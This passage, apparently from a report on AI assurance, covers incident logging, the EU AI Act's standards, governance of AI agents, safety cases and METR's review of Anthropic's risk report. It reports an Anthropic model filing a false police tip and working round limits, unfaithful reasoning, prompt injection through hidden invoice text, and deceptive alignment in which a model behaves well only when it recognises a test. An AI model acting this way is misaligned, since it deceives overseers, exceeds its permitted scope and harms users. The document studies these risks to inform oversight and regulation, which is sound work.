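Those two months include both the time Anthropic took to notice and the time it took to tell anyone, and a useful requirement would limit each separately. Software could detect these incidents without anyone reading every transcript, because submitting a form to an outside website is a distinct event, much like a car's emergency manoeuvre. It could time-stamp each submission and alert a person if the site wasn't on an approved list. Three days after detection would be a reasonable limit for telling the affected organisation. An assessor could test both limits by having a model submit a form to a dummy website, then measuring how long the company takes to notice and to contact the site's operator.

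Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the case, since the police had apparently taken the tip for ordinary spam. But outsiders know only about the cases a company finds and chooses to disclose. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. The Act's definition of these centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a false tip would probably not qualify.

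*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports a broader adverse event reporting system that combines mandatory and voluntary reports. It cites aviation, where people who volunteer safety information receive limited immunity from enforcement. Immunity would probably bring in more reports of minor incidents, which companies otherwise have good reason to conceal. It shouldn't cover a company that, like Cruise, had a duty to report an incident and left out the worst part.

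### Whether a log can show why

A log can establish what a learned system received and what it did, but the reason for its action is harder to find. Suppose a robotaxi brakes hard on an empty bridge and a lorry runs into it. The time series shows that the software requested full braking, and the images show a dark shadow across the road. The shadow may have caused the braking, but the log shows only that the two occurred together.

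Engineers can also replay the event. They load the same version of the model, feed it the recorded images and check that it brakes again. Then they remove the shadow from the images and repeat the test. If the model no longer brakes, the shadow was part of the cause. To learn why the model treats such shadows as obstacles, they have to test other shadows and search the training data.

Engineers can replay an event accurately only if the record includes the exact software version, full-quality sensor data and any state the model retained from before the recording began. An authority could address Japan's concern about reproducing the behaviour of end-to-end systems by requiring a test before approval. The maker would have to show that, for at least nineteen of twenty recorded events from test cars, the stored data reproduce the car's actions.

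Transcripts preserve the reasoning that many language models write out, but investigators can't rely on it as a short cut, because the experiment with hints described earlier showed that it can leave out what changed the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's account with its internal workings. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The researchers' method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so in 2025 it was not yet ready for routine use in investigations.

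Repetition is often more practical. For the false police tip, investigators could give the same model the same task 100 times, then another 100 times with an added sentence saying that the website is real. Suppose it submitted a tip in 30 of the first 100 runs and 2 of the second. That would be good evidence that the model had acted partly because nothing told it the site was real. Investigators still wouldn't know exactly what happened inside the model during the original incident. The Air France investigators never knew exactly what the co-pilot was thinking either, and they couldn't repeat the flight to test their explanations.

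## How the EU AI Act turns duties into technical standards

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to keep automatic logs. Some of these systems have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sorting job applications, scoring borrowers or recognising faces. Others are products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, or safety components of those products, if the relevant law requires an outside safety check. The Act also requires makers to manage risks, inform the organisations that use the system (deployers), make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. It states these duties in general terms and leaves the technical detail to standards.

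### From a legal duty to a specification

The EU has regulated many products this way since 1985. The law sets "essential requirements", for example that a toy must be safe, without describing every test. The European Commission then asks the European standards bodies to work out how a maker can meet the requirements, and their expert committees write standards. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a maker who follows it gets a "presumption of conformity". Authorities must assume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*, a Romanian news article, explains that companies may use other methods but must prove that these satisfy the law.

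Before selling the product, the maker completes a conformity assessment, alone or with an outside body, then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. National market surveillance authorities can later demand the documents, test the product and order it off the market. A large company that breaches the AI Act's high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But in October 2026 member states were still setting up these authorities, according to a legal consultant quoted in Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026).

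In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to produce AI standards in ten areas by April 2025. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, missed the deadline. The first standard cited in the Official Journal was EN 18286, on quality management. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires a quality management system. The presumption does not cover risk management, logs, transparency, oversight or accuracy. JTC 21 has drafted separate standards for these.

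According to Gândul, the Commission says a European standard takes six years on average to produce, and it wants to cut that to four. At the average pace, the standards the Commission requested in 2023 would be ready in 2029.

### What applies now and what doesn't

In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The reasons given in its recitals are late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

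| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and to mark or disclose AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes child abuse material or intimate images without consent, and the marking duty for generators sold before August 2026 |
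| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products, postponed from 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The new dates don't depend on the standards being ready, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) emphasises. If the standards are late again, makers will have to meet the duties without them.

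Critics of the delay disagree about what is wrong with it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only postponed its requirements. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, by contrast, reports the worry that the delay gives companies a reason to release risky systems early, because systems already on the market when the duties begin need to comply only if their design changes significantly.

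The exemption is wide because it covers a whole type and model. A company could sell one copy of a recruitment program in November 2027 and thousands of identical copies afterwards without meeting the high-risk duties. The program would lose the exemption if the company significantly changed its design, and most software changes often. Authorities will therefore need each product's version history and a clearer idea of which updates count as significant.

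### What an assessor could test

The wording of the first four duties below is in *Article 9*, *Article 12*, *Article 13* and *Article 14* of the European Commission's online edition of the Act.

| Duty | What an assessor could test | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Whether the maker set thresholds before testing, and whether the system met them | Which remaining risk is "acceptable" |
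| Record-keeping (Article 12) | Whether an investigator can reconstruct a sample of decisions from the log | Which events are "relevant" |
| Transparency to deployers (Article 13) | Whether the instructions contain every required item, and whether staff who read them interpret the output correctly | What is "sufficiently transparent" |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Whether staff notice planted errors, override them and stop the system safely | Which measures are "commensurate with" its risks and autonomy |
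| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Whether outside tests reproduce the declared accuracy, and how the system copes with faults and attacks | Which level is "appropriate" |

The Act fixes the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for a wanted person's face. That log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record for everything else. A bank could log every loan decision without logging which version of the model made it, so nobody could replay the decision. The minimum period for keeping logs is only six months, so an applicant who complains after eight months may find the record gone.

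Article 13 has the longest checklist. It requires instructions that state, among other things, the system's purpose, tested accuracy, foreseeable risks and maintenance needs. Several items apply only "where applicable" or "when appropriate", including how well the system performs for particular groups of people. An assessor can easily check that the instructions are complete, but that doesn't show that anyone understands them. To test this, the assessor could give them to twenty loan officers and ask what a score of 0.7 means. If half of them think it means a 70% chance of repayment when it is a ranking, the system is hardly "sufficiently transparent". The instructions are written for deployers, so a refused applicant has to rely on a separate right to an explanation from the deployer.

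Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely on it too much. An on-screen warning might satisfy that wording, but some drivers in the test-track experiment described earlier crashed despite explicit warnings. The requirement for a stop button is easier to test because the system must come to a halt "in a safe state". Recruitment software can stop at any moment, but a surgical robot halfway through a cut needs a plan for stopping, which an assessor can test on a model patient.

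Article 15 requires makers to declare how accurate their system is, but it sets no minimum. A maker who honestly declares 70% accuracy has met this duty, but someone still has to decide whether 70% is enough for that use. The Act also requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. No system could meet this requirement if it were read literally, because engineers can always add another backup.

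### Risk management in the draft standard

Article 9 requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but doesn't set a limit or specify who judges. In 2023 the Commission asked for a standard on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that both makers and authorities could use. JTC 21's draft for this duty, prEN 18228, covers those risks over a system's whole life, with explicit attention to vulnerable people.

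That scope matters because many companies already define risk differently. ISO 31000, a widely used international guide, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in practice usually means the organisation's own. Under that definition, a bank might treat unfair loan refusals mainly as a threat to its reputation. The AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, so the bank also has to consider how unfair refusals harm applicants.

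A general standard can't supply the missing limit, because the same document has to cover talking toys, surgical robots and recruitment software. Product standards of this kind usually require makers to set their own criteria in advance and record them, as ISO 14971 does for medical devices. Article 9 similarly requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". An assessor can check from the dates on the documents whether these were set before testing. Such a check would have raised questions about the two different limits for missed detections in the safety case for SMIRK, the simulated braking system.

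Suppose the maker of a recruitment program decides before testing that the program may wrongly reject at most 2% of qualified applicants, and wants to be 95% confident of this. It tests the program on 1,000 applications from people known to be qualified, and the program rejects 12. The observed rate is 1.2% and the 95% upper bound is about 1.9%, so the program passes. But if 100 of these applicants had taken a career break to raise children, and 6 of the 12 rejections were in this group, the program rejected 6% of them and less than 1% of everyone else.

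The assessor can verify this arithmetic and still not know whether 2% was a reasonable limit, or whether parents returning to work needed a separate one. A narrower standard for recruitment software could settle both questions. Until one exists, the maker decides, and an authority or a court may disagree years later.

### When makers may assess themselves

Under EU product law, an outside assessor designated by a member state is called a notified body. The AI Act requires assessment by one less often than many people expect.

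| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as recruitment and credit scoring | The maker |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The maker, if it fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications, and otherwise a notified body |
| Annex I products, such as toys and medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires |

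The Act's drafters limited outside assessment, at least at first, because they reasoned that certifiers had experience with product safety but little with risks such as unfair hiring. This is understandable, but it means the maker of a credit-scoring system decides for itself whether the system is "appropriately" accurate. An outsider may examine the evidence only after something goes wrong.

If neither harmonised standards nor Commission specifications cover the requirements by December 2027, every maker of a new face recognition system will need a notified body to assess it. Some laws on Annex I products let makers who follow harmonised standards skip this outside check. The Omnibus allows this for products containing high-risk AI only if the maker has also applied standards or specifications covering all the AI requirements.

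Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, choosing self-assessment or describing a component as a convenience doesn't remove a product's high-risk status. In one of the draft's examples, software that makes a gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently is a safety component because its failure could produce carbon monoxide.

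Notified bodies already designated under product laws may assess AI for now if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Omnibus lists codes for the kinds of AI a body can be designated to assess, including one for emerging technologies such as AI agents.

### Autonomous machines

Most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to driverless cars or aircraft because they fall under Section B of Annex I, which leaves the EU to write matching requirements into vehicle and aviation law. The Omnibus moved machinery into the same section. A delivery robot or driverless forklift therefore has to meet the Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027. The Commission must add AI requirements to that regulation by August 2028.

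Until standards for AI in machinery exist, makers can use the AI Act's standards to gain a presumption of conformity with those added requirements. The French occupational safety organisation EUROGIP notes that none exist yet but that the regulation's essential health and safety requirements still apply.

Some of these requirements are more concrete than the AI Act's. Where an autonomous mobile machine needs a supervisor, that person must be able to receive information from it remotely, stop and restart it, and move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate while this supervisory function is inactive. An assessor can test this on a delivery robot by cutting its connection, but must still interpret the result, because a robot that stops halfway across a road complies with the wording without making anyone safer.

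The robot may need a notified body, because the regulation requires one for safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". This clearly covers a pedestrian detector that keeps learning while the robot is in use, but it is less clear whether it covers one that engineers train once and then freeze. If it doesn't, the maker could probably assess the robot without a notified body. The robot would probably also avoid the new AI requirements, since high-risk status depends on whether the product's law requires an outside check. Less scrutiny for the frozen detector would be odd, because its mistakes would be just as dangerous.

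### Certificates for management systems

Companies that sell AI increasingly advertise certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. Before awarding one, an auditor checks that the organisation has policies for AI, assigns responsibilities, assesses the effects of its systems and corrects problems. The standard lists 38 controls, and an organisation may omit some if it justifies doing so. Certificates typically last three years, with a shorter annual audit.

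An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate describes an organisation, not a product. A company could have excellent procedures and still sell face recognition that often fails on people with dark skin, perhaps because staff correctly recorded the problem and a manager accepted it. The standard also doesn't give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. EN 18286 also concerns how the maker works, but it does give that presumption for Article 17, because JTC 21 wrote it for that duty, which includes monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents.

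Evidence about a product consists of test results for a particular version in stated conditions. A hospital offered diagnostic software by a certified company should still ask how the version it will install performed on patients like its own. The certificate is useful because test results can be out of date after the next update, and a company with sound procedures is more likely to repeat the tests.

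### Whether private committees should decide

National standards bodies nominate the experts who write JTC 21's standards, and participation requires time and money. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, counted 143 committee members in early 2025, of whom 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. Critics argue that such a committee should not settle questions about people's rights.

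In hiring, for example, American federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign of discrimination if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. A program that shortlists 30% of men and 24% of women just passes. Working out how to measure this ratio is a technical task, but choosing the limit is a decision about rights because it affects how many women must be shortlisted. If the program shortlists 30% of men, a limit of 0.8 allows it to shortlist 240 of 1,000 female applicants, while a limit of 0.95 would require 285.

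The public also struggles to follow the committees' work. Standards bodies often sell the documents, although European courts have ruled that standards cited in EU law are part of that law and must be free to read. Gândul reports that the Commission has proposed free access to about 3,650 of them. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about the AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

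Defenders reply that legislators cannot write test methods. Few members of parliament could say how many images a face recognition test needs, and amending a law whenever the methods improved would take years. The Commission can also refuse to cite a poor standard or write its own specifications. Companies are free to ignore the standards, but in practice a small company may be unable to develop its own methods, and a maker of face recognition that ignores them has to pay for an assessment by a notified body.

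The reply justifies letting committees decide how to measure, but not letting them set limits such as 0.8, which ministers or the Commission could set after a public debate. Even then, a committee that chooses one measure of fairness partly decides what fairness means, because a program that wrongly rejects qualified men and women equally often may still shortlist them at different rates. JTC 21 could at least publish the measures it rejected and its reasons, which would give a parliament or court something specific to overrule.

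## Applying the requirements to AI agents

The duties the EU imposes, like most tests for cars and robots, depend on the system's stated purpose. A robotaxi carries passengers in a particular city, so its maker can list the junctions it will cross. An AI agent often gets its purpose only when someone types an instruction, so its maker can't list in advance the situations it will face.

A hypothetical AI agent handles invoices for a building firm with 40 employees. The office manager connects it to the firm's email, accounts software and bank, and tells it to "keep the suppliers paid". It compares each invoice with the order, pays it, and writes to the supplier if something looks wrong. The job is less narrow than it sounds, because a supplier may also send a contract to sign, a link to a new payment website or a threat of legal action. The instruction could be read as either covering or excluding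 these.

### What changes when the system is software

The invoice agent has no fixed operational design domain, because its operating conditions depend on whatever arrives in the inbox. Its range of possible behaviour is also much larger. With 20 tools and ten-step tasks, there are 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, possible sequences of actions, compared with 16,856 combinations of conditions for the sign-reading system described earlier. Most of these sequences are pointless and the agent would never try them, but nobody can list in advance the ones it will try.

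The tools an agent uses change too. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) found that 20 of the 30 widely used agents it surveyed support the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting AI models to other software. The company that runs a connected tool can update it overnight. If the accounts software adds a "pay all outstanding" command, the agent gains a power that no test covered, even though its model and instructions have not changed.

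Attackers can also target an agent through the text it reads. In a prompt injection, they hide instructions in that text, such as white text on an invoice saying that the supplier's bank details have changed. In 2025, security researchers found that Perplexity's Comet, an agent that operates a web browser, could treat the contents of a malicious web page as commands. Vehicle engineers can handle deliberate attacks in a separate security argument, but that separation is harder to maintain for an agent whose ordinary work is reading documents from strangers.

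Many failures by AI agents leave no obvious sign. A payment to a fraudster looks like any other payment until the real supplier complains, perhaps weeks later, and the false police tip from an Anthropic model had passed for ordinary spam. Agents also lack a natural unit of exposure, such as the mile for cars. One task may take two minutes and another two days, so a failure rate per task depends heavily on how the maker counts tasks.

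METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, plots agents' incidents on two scales. One is overreach, or how far an agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope and boundaries, and the other is deceptiveness. The scales help to show whether an agent might attempt something harmful, but they don't measure loss. If a building firm's invoice agent misread an account number and sent £40,000 to a stranger, the incident would score low on both scales. The firm would need a separate record of what its agent's mistakes cost.

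Stopping an agent safely is also harder than parking a vehicle at the roadside. If someone halts an agent midway through 60 payments, 30 suppliers may have been paid without anyone being sure which ones. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four agents that act autonomously had no documented stop option, and on some business platforms a customer can't stop one agent without stopping all of them.

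### Scales of agent autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. The table applies these roles to the invoice agent and adds evidence an assessor might reasonably want at each level.

| Level | User's role | The invoice agent | Evidence an assessor might want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Drafts a payment when the manager asks | Accurate drafts |
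| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the invoices with the manager, and either can take over | A record of who did what |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans the week's payments and asks about unclear ones | Tests of whether it asks when it should |
| 4 | Approver | Pays by itself, except in cases that need approval | Enforced limits, and tests of whether the manager catches bad requests |
| 5 | Observer | Pays everything while the manager can watch or switch it off | Enforced limits, automatic detection of errors and a safe way to stop |

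Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from the model's capability, so a developer can restrict a very capable model to Level 2. They also propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may run, given its technical design and its surroundings. This would resemble type approval for vehicles. The invoice agent's certificate would need to lapse whenever a connected tool gained a new function, which could happen every few weeks.

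One product can span several levels, which makes a single rating misleading. Staufer and colleagues place ordinary chat at Level 1, "deep research" functions in similar products at Levels 3 to 5, and browser agents at Levels 4 and 5. When one chat window covers most of this range, users may not realise which request will trigger real actions.

The level also doesn't measure how much damage an agent can do. A Level 5 agent that sorts holiday photographs is less worrying than a Level 3 agent with access to a bank account. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates autonomy separately from efficacy (how far the agent can affect its surroundings), the complexity of its goals and the generality of its abilities. Aviation regulators similarly rate autonomy and criticality on separate scales. The building firm's cheapest way to reduce efficacy is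 to give the agent its own bank account and keep little money in it.

### What official bodies ask

Singapore was the first country to publish a governance framework written specifically for agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched the framework in January 2026, building on general AI guidance from 2020, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). Baker McKenzie (2026) summarises its four parts: assess and limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and enable users to act responsibly.

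The framework covers organisations that buy agents as well as those that build them, so a construction firm in Singapore couldn't leave everything to its software supplier. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The authority had already issued an update by 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

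Limiting risks in advance is the easiest of the four parts to check. An assessor can ask for a dated list of the agent's tools and spending limits and check whether it predates the agent's first payment. "Meaningfully accountable" needs more interpretation. If an office manager has to approve 300 payments in a morning, she is accountable in name only and will take the blame for errors she had no time to find. A usable criterion would require that the accountable person have the authority to switch the agent off and enough time to read each payment before approving it.

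In the United States, the standards institute NIST has left most of the work to industry. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. NIST first invited comments on agent security until 9 March and on a concept paper about identity and authorisation until 2 April. It also planned meetings from April about barriers to adoption in particular sectors.

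NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the project's web page, also describes plans for voluntary guidelines and security evaluations that could help consumers compare products. The evaluations could matter most to an assessor because they would supply a test method. Because the initiative's stated aims are confident adoption and American leadership, it will probably produce better specifications for identity, which helps agents do business with one another, than for human approval, which slows them down.

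The EU's AI Act covers agents under its general rules for AI. Its definition of an AI system includes software with "varying levels of autonomy", and most of its duties depend on the system's intended purpose. Paying invoices is not a high-risk use, but a firm's agent that does this could enter the high-risk category if a manager also told it to shortlist bricklayers, because sorting job applications is a high-risk use.

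Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Whether one typed instruction amounts to such a change is debatable. If it does, a small firm could become legally responsible for the risk management and technical documents of a product it barely understands. If it doesn't, the maker of a general agent could avoid the duties by not mentioning recruitment in its marketing.

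Two other parts of the Act apply whatever the agent's purpose. One is the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, so the invoice agent's emails to suppliers would need to make clear that software wrote them. The other sets duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, and the criteria for identifying them include a model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

### Identity, limits and approval as tests

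None of these texts gives a pass mark. The table turns three common demands into criteria for the invoice agent, with invented figures.

| Demand | Criterion | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Recipients can verify that a message or payment came from the agent, and the log links it to a software version, an instruction and a person | Trace 50 random payments back to a person, and send 20 forged messages, all of which recipients must be able to detect |
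| Limits on action | Without approval, the agent can pay no more than £2,000 at once or £6,000 a day, and only to accounts on a list it can't edit | Attempt payments just above and below each limit, and hide instructions in 300 invoices |
| Human approval | The manager approves larger payments and new accounts, and sees the details that the bank will receive | Plant false requests among real ones and count how many she rejects |

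Many agents would fail the identity criterion. Of the 30 in the Index, seven published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could check, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, which lets a website check them against a public key. A valid signature identifies only the product that sent the request, so the log must also record who instructed the agent. If the invoice agent uses the manager's own bank login, it fails the criterion because the bank's records will name her as the payer even for payments the agent made.

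Where a limit on an agent's actions is enforced matters most. If the limit is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, an assessor who tries 300 hidden attacks and sees none succeed can conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1% of such attacks would work, but a new kind of attack might succeed much more often. If the bank enforces the limit, the agent cannot exceed it through that account whatever it reads, and a few test payments are enough to confirm the setting. The criterion should therefore require enforcement outside the model wherever possible. The daily total is necessary because an agent could otherwise pay a £20,000 invoice in ten parts.

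An agent may also look for a way round a limit, as Claude did in most of the website incidents that Anthropic disclosed. To test for this, the assessor could give the invoice agent a genuine £3,000 bill, marked urgent, on a day when the manager is away. The agent passes if it waits or tells someone, and fails if it splits the bill or opens an account with another payment service.

The approval test takes the longest. The manager would have to catch 59 out of 59 false requests to show with 95% confidence that she catches at least 95% of them, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If false requests are as rare as 1 in 100, she would have to handle about 5,900 requests, which would take nearly 200 working days at 30 a day. The maker could get results sooner by pooling them from several customers or by planting false requests more often, though planting more will exaggerate how alert people are.

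The information shown to the manager is just as important. If the approval screen shows the agent's own summary, a deceived agent will display the supplier's name with the fraudster's account number. The software should instead take the details from the payment order itself. An assessor can check this by changing the order and seeing whether the screen changes too.

A setting can also remove the requirement that someone approve an agent's actions. In HubSpot's Breeze, a platform where businesses build agents, actions require approval by default, but agents triggered by an event can run without it. An assessor should test the agent as the firm has configured it, since the maker's demonstration may have used safer settings.

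### What makers disclose

Buyers can rarely find evidence of this kind. Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates and kept those that were publicly available, usable without programming skill, fairly autonomous, able to handle general tasks, and important by measures such as search volume or the developer's market value. The sample has 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms. For each agent, they searched information public by the end of 2025 for 45 specific details.

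| Public information | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A reward scheme or channel for reporting security flaws | 18 |
| A general AI safety framework | 15 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Isolation of the agent from other systems | 9 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| A safety document about the agent itself, beyond its underlying model | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

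Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety, which makes 240 entries across the sample, and the researchers found no information for 135 of them. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had information in one each. The paper reports that four agents have a safety document, but one of its case studies puts the number at two.

An empty field doesn't prove that a maker ran no tests. The researchers used public material and didn't test the agents themselves. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The figures are also nearly a year old. A full set of entries is weak evidence of safety, because publishing a bad test result still counts as disclosure. Still, more makers published capability scores than safety results, so some could evidently test agents and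 publicise the results when it suited them.

The gap between the model and the finished agent may be more serious. Almost all the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and most makers relied on another company's safety documents. Those documents can't cover tools, memory and permissions that somebody else adds later. With Breeze, HubSpot can't foresee every use, the customer can't inspect the model, and OpenAI, which supplies the model, has little reason to know about either of them. A buyer should ask for test results on the complete agent. The building firm needs to know how often the agent pays forged invoices, and a report on how well the model refuses to help make weapons doesn't measure that.

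### Safety cases for frontier models

Many agents share a few models, so a flaw in one model can affect many products. This is one reason to assess the most capable models, often called frontier models, in their own right. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed an early method for doing this in *Safety Cases* (2024). The developer first defines the system, including the people and infrastructure around the model, and the outcomes it must not cause, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The developer then works out how each part of the system could contribute to those outcomes and argues that the risk is acceptably low. The arguments come in four kinds.

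| Argument | Central claim | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried | A new tool or technique reveals an ability that tests missed |
| Control | Safeguards would prevent the catastrophe | The model or a user finds a way round them |
| Trustworthiness | The model behaves well even when it could do harm | It behaves well only when it recognises a test |
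| Deference | A trustworthy AI adviser judges the model to be safe | The adviser is wrong or has the same flaw |

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as models became more capable. In *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues wrote that every safety case needs a scope, safety objectives, arguments and evidence. They thought companies could use these cases in their own decisions and governments could later require them, but acknowledged it was still unclear what a good one would look like. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and Britain's AI Security Institute has published templates and sketches.

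In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that this work relies on the reputation of safety cases but leaves out most of the method. Their main complaint is that the new cases argue mostly from tests at the time of release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in a test. Habli also helped to develop the BIG argument, so he has a stake in the older tradition.

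They would start the case before training and continue it until the developer retires the model. The top-level claim in their example is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The example examines two dangers, which are deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each danger, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. To reduce the weapons risk, the developer might filter the training data, train the model to refuse, and add further safeguards because refusal training is imperfect. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. An assessor could at least check who that person was, what they knew and when they signed.

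Feakins and colleagues also find faults in the arguments. One published template uses only evidence to support the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, and doesn't explain why that evidence is sufficient. They also question the threshold for catastrophe. Giving a model the wrong goal is a recognised hazard, and it is odd to count it only once the damage reaches billions of dollars. A case with that threshold would not cover a £40,000 loss to a building firm.

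Their own treatment of extreme risks is less convincing. They note that if the harm from an existential catastrophe is effectively infinite, multiplying it by even a tiny probability gives an infinite risk. They turn to the British rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company may stop adding safety measures when the cost of more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the harm really is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate to reducing it, so the rule doesn't provide a stopping point either.

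Earlier work already answers some of the criticism. Clymer and colleagues said their framework could be adapted to decide whether to continue training, and researchers at the AI Security Institute have discussed steps during development, though Feakins and colleagues think that discussion gives little detail. A stronger defence is that the aircraft comparison assumes engineers know which design decisions produce safety. Engineers understand why a thicker beam makes a wing stronger much better than anyone understands which training decisions make a model honest. Developers will therefore have to rely more on tests of the finished model than aircraft engineers do on tests of a finished wing. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to transfer badly.

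The criticism applies much more strongly to what happens after release, especially with agents. Tests at launch can't cover a tool that someone connects a month later. They also miss models that a company uses internally before, or instead of, selling them. METR likewise considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than assessments of a single model at release.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, would drop safety cases for now. He argues that asking developers to show that a model is safe harms their reasoning, much as Nancy Leveson argued about older safety cases. He would instead have developers publish risk reports that set out the evidence and estimate the size of the risk. Feakins and colleagues reply that a properly made safety case already gathers evidence about risk throughout development. The difference may be small in practice, but a safety case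 has failed if it concludes that the risk is moderate, which is a valid conclusion for a risk report.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows how close the two formats can be. Anthropic uses eight claims to support its conclusion about misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers didn't intend. Among other things, it argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from narrower kinds. One supporting claim is about how Anthropic trained the models, so the report includes some of the development evidence that Feakins and colleagues want.

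Anthropic supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment with four lines of evidence, two of which it says make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable, but the strength of the combined evidence depends on how independent they are. To take invented numbers, if three independent lines of evidence each cut the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of five, together they cut them by a factor of 125. But if all three rely on tests that the model can recognise, a model that behaves well only in tests would pass them all, and the combined factor could be close to five. Anthropic lists this kind of test recognition among the report's limitations.

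The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude may well catch mistakes, but a model that might be hiding its aims can't independently confirm that it isn't.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's outside view in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments, which did not affect the conclusions.

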